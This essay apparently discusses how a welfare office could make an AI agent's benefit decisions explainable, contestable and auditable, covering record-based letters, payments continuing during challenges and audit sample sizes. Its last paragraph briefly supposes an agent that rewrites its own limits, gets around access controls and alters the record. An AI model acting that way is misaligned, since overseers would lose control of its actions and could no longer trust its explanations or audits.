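| gemma4:31b | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

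Dividing the job made two models more accurate and the other two less accurate, so an office shouldn't assume that a decision it can trace is more likely to be right. The software sometimes discarded correct verdicts because the model hadn't supplied a valid quotation. The test covered only 36 cases, each run once, so the results are only a rough guide.

Telling the models exactly what information each item required was more clearly useful. All four models did better with these instructions, and gemma4 recognised 13 of the 14 incomplete items with them, compared with 7 without. The welfare office could similarly tell its agent not to record a payment as wages without evidence of an employer or of paid work.

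A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. The agent could accurately quote the claimant's message about a night shift and misunderstand it completely.

The office would also have to change what happens when evidence is missing. The billing software withholds approval, which is sensible for a doctor's bill. If the benefit agent can't tell what a transfer was for, the office should keep paying and ask the claimant, rather than treat the missing evidence as grounds for a debt, as Robodebt did.

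### Writing and checking the letter

The office can now produce a letter by filling in a template from the record. The claimant's might read:

> We plan to stop your benefit on 30 June because we recorded £400 in undeclared wages in May, which is over the £150 limit. We treated a transfer on 3 May as wages, citing your message of 2 May about a "night shift". We did not ask the sender what the money was for. If it was not wages, please tell us. We will keep paying you until we have considered your reply.

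The agent doesn't compose any of this, so it can't add a reason that is missing from the record. The sentence about the sender is probably the most useful, because it shows her what the office failed to check.

The letter could still be wrong about why the agent recorded the transfer as wages. The agent cited the message, but the claimant's poor spelling may have influenced it more. The office can test this by rerunning the case several times without the message, and then with the spelling corrected.

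Someone has to check that the edited file differs only in the intended way. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how the wording of complaints affects automated decisions, uses two outside language models to compare each rewritten complaint with the original. Without seeing the decisions, the models list any differences in amounts, dates, responsibility or other facts. The office could use the same check, but people should also review some of the files.

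The office could also run the case with another model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that a person has grounds to overturn a decision if equally well-supported models disagree about her. If one model classifies the transfer as wages and an equally accurate one classifies it as a repayment, the income the office records for her depends on which supplier it chose. The office should give such cases to a caseworker. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence of a correct decision than it seems, because language models share many of their errors.

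### Paying until someone hears the challenge

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a practical test of whether people can contest a decision. They must be able to see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and the company that provides the system must not control whether a review happens.

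Even a prompt review comes too late if the claimant has no money for food in the meantime. Suppose the benefit is £100 a week, all 58,500 people the agent flagged in the example of a million claims challenge the decision, and the office takes six weeks to hear them. If the office keeps paying during those weeks, it spends £35.1 million. The 9,000 people who committed fraud receive £5.4 million of this, which the office can try to recover. If it stops paying until it has heard the challenges, 49,500 honest people go without £29.7 million that the law entitles them to.

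For this step, the office needs legal authority to keep paying, the money to do so, and enough caseworkers to hear the challenges, but no new technology.

### When the decision rests on judgement

The design works only when there is a rule to apply. Suppose the benefit depended instead on whether the claimant can reasonably be expected to work. Her doctor reports severe pain on most days, but she cooks for herself and once flew to a funeral. No formula settles this, and two experienced assessors could disagree without either making a mistake.

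| Step | If a stated rule decides | If judgement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the point of decision | Feasible now | Feasible now |
| Record evidence, tools and instructions | Feasible, if the office can keep the same model | The same |
| Let the agent find facts and a rule decide | Feasible for clear rules, although the agent may get facts wrong | Fails, because there is no rule to apply |
| Take the letter's reasons from the record | Feasible | The letter can list the evidence but not how the agent weighed it |
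| Rerun the case | Feasible for samples and appeals | Shows which facts mattered, but not whether they should have |
| Keep paying until a challenge is heard | Feasible with money and legal authority | The same for benefits; a rejected job applicant has no payment to continue |

The office could invent a rule that awards points for cooking, walking and travelling. It could then explain every decision accurately, but it would have replaced the legal question with an easier one. Arkansas did something similar when it replaced its nurses' judgement with a system that sorted people into 23 groups.

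Rerunning the case would still help the claimant. If the agent refused her in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 4 when the office removed the flight, she would know that she was refused because she had travelled to a funeral. She could argue that one bad day of travelling is little evidence that she can work five days a week. But more runs can't establish how much weight the flight deserved. Someone has to give reasons for that weight, so for this kind of decision an explanation rule in effect requires a person to make the judgement, or at least to adopt it as their own.

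The boundary isn't sharp, because even deciding what counts as "wages" can require judgement. If the sister regularly pays the claimant more than the shopping cost, the extra might be a gift, or it might be payment for doing the shopping.

### What 299 correct decisions prove

Suppose an auditor randomly chooses 299 of the agent's decisions, investigates them thoroughly and finds no errors. If 1% of all the agent's decisions were wrong, the chance of choosing 299 correct ones in a row would be

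0.99^299 ≈ 4.95%

If more than 1% were wrong, the chance would be even lower. A clean sample therefore lets the auditor rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. With 298 decisions, the chance would be slightly above 5%, so 299 is the smallest sample that works. If the auditor had found one error, she would have needed a sample of 473 to make the same claim. She should fix the sample size before she starts.

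At an hour per case, 299 investigations would take one caseworker only about nine weeks. The auditor would need about 3,000 correct decisions to rule out an error rate of 0.1%.

But the result is an average over everyone. Suppose the agent makes 100,000 decisions, 1,000 of them about people who share money with relatives. If it gets half of those 1,000 wrong and everything else right, it makes 500 errors, an overall error rate of 0.5%.

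A random sample of 299 would contain about three people from this group. The auditor would have about a 22% chance (0.995^299) of finding no errors. She would then correctly report that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, even though the agent's decisions about these 1,000 people were no more accurate than coin tosses. If she looked only at the three people from the group and found no errors, she could rule out only error rates above about 63%.

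The auditor has to sample the group separately to say anything useful about it. For a group of 1,000, she would need to check about 260 decisions and find them all correct to rule out an error rate of 1%. She should always take a separate sample of the people the agent decided against, because most of its decisions may be approvals that nobody would contest. But she can't sample a group that nobody has thought of, and even when someone has, the office may not know who belongs to it.

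Auditors also need a standard to judge the agent against. Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should do at least as well as a person would in the same situation, since society already accepts that standard. This works where someone has measured how well people do. Often nobody has, and the comparison could then excuse an agent for doing as badly as the office it replaced. An agent could also be as accurate as caseworkers on average but make mistakes about different people.

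### Objections to requiring explanations

Cost and delay are the most common complaints about an explainability requirement. The requirement need not slow down approvals, because few people want an explanation of why they got what they asked for. Most of the design cost is also one-off, since the office writes the template and codes the rule once. Hearings are expensive partly because the agent makes mistakes, so an office with an accurate agent would pay less for them. The complaints are more convincing for small decisions, since nobody should have to preserve a model for years because it refused someone a £20 refund.

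Claimants might also use the explanations to cheat. Publishing the £150 limit doesn't add much to this risk, as claimants are entitled to know the law. Telling people that the agent searches for the word "shift" is riskier, since someone with undeclared work could avoid using the word. The office can partly deal with this by telling a claimant what it held against them while keeping secret how it chooses whom to investigate. Auditors would then have to examine the selection, because it could be unfair without claimants knowing.

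*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes letting people choose a limited number of changes to their own case and see what the model would have decided. A claimant could ask what would have happened without the May transfer. This would help her find mistakes. The limit would make it harder to search for a way around the system, though people could still pool their answers.

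Companies object that explanations would expose their trade secrets. With this design, the letter contains only the rule, the facts and the evidence, so the office doesn't need to reveal how the vendor's model works. Auditors need more access. Reed and colleagues point out that British financial regulation already makes firms require audit access from companies they outsource work to, and that suppliers have responded by offering suitable contracts. They expect AI suppliers to resist making promises about agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. A government department could choose another supplier, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever contract it can get.

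The objection I would expect to be hardest to answer is left out of the bargaining over secrets and costs altogether.

Explanations may reassure people without informing them. A letter with a date, an amount and a quotation looks careful even when the agent has misread the quotation, and a claimant who trusts it may give up a challenge she would have won. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* makes a related criticism of standard explanation methods. An odd result, such as a larger loan request improving an applicant's chances, shows that the model is wrong about some case close to hers without showing that it is wrong about her.

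The office can test whether its letters inform anyone. It could recruit 200 volunteers and give each of them an invented claimant's bank records and a decision containing a planted mistake. Half would get the full letter and half a bare notice that the benefit will stop. If 60 people with the letter found the mistake, compared with 20 of the others, the letter would be helping people find errors. If the numbers were about equal, the letter might reassure people, but it wouldn't help them find errors. The office should also include some correct decisions, to see whether the letter discourages hopeless challenges.

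### Which rule fits which decision

The choice depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it in time, and whether a stated rule settles the case once the facts are known.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Stated rule? | Most suitable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a £20 refund | Small | Easily | Usually | Audits, with a simple way to complain |
| Stopping a benefit over undeclared wages | Severe | Only if payments continue | Yes, once the facts are clear | Explanation and contestation; a caseworker settles unclear facts |
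| Rejecting a job applicant | Often serious | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Only for fixed requirements, such as a licence | Explanation for fixed requirements; otherwise a person's judgement, with audits by group |
| Choosing which scans a specialist reads first | Potentially fatal | Sometimes | No, but later diagnoses reveal errors | Audits against those diagnoses, with every scan still read |
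| Refusing parole | Severe | No, because lost time is gone | No | A person decides and gives reasons |

Auditing alone is most defensible when mistakes are small or the organisation reliably finds out about them. It can also make sense when the alternative is no service. Reed and colleagues suggest that society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist if specialists are scarce and the system greatly shortens the wait. A patient who would otherwise wait six months could reasonably accept such a system.

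Explaining decisions and letting people contest them works well when the decisions depend on facts those people can dispute. The disabled claimant knows who sent her the £400, and she can prove it if the office tells her that the transfer is the problem and keeps paying her while she replies. A prisoner can't disprove a prediction about what he will do after his release, so a right to contest it helps him less.

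Requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect is most valuable when nobody can undo the harm and no rule decides the case. Reviewers also have their weakest record on these decisions, so if only a board can refuse parole, auditors should check the board as strictly as the software.

A ban on fully autonomous agents doesn't depend on the type of decision. An agent that can rewrite its own limits could also get around the access controls and alter the record, and then the office couldn't rely on its explanations or its audits.
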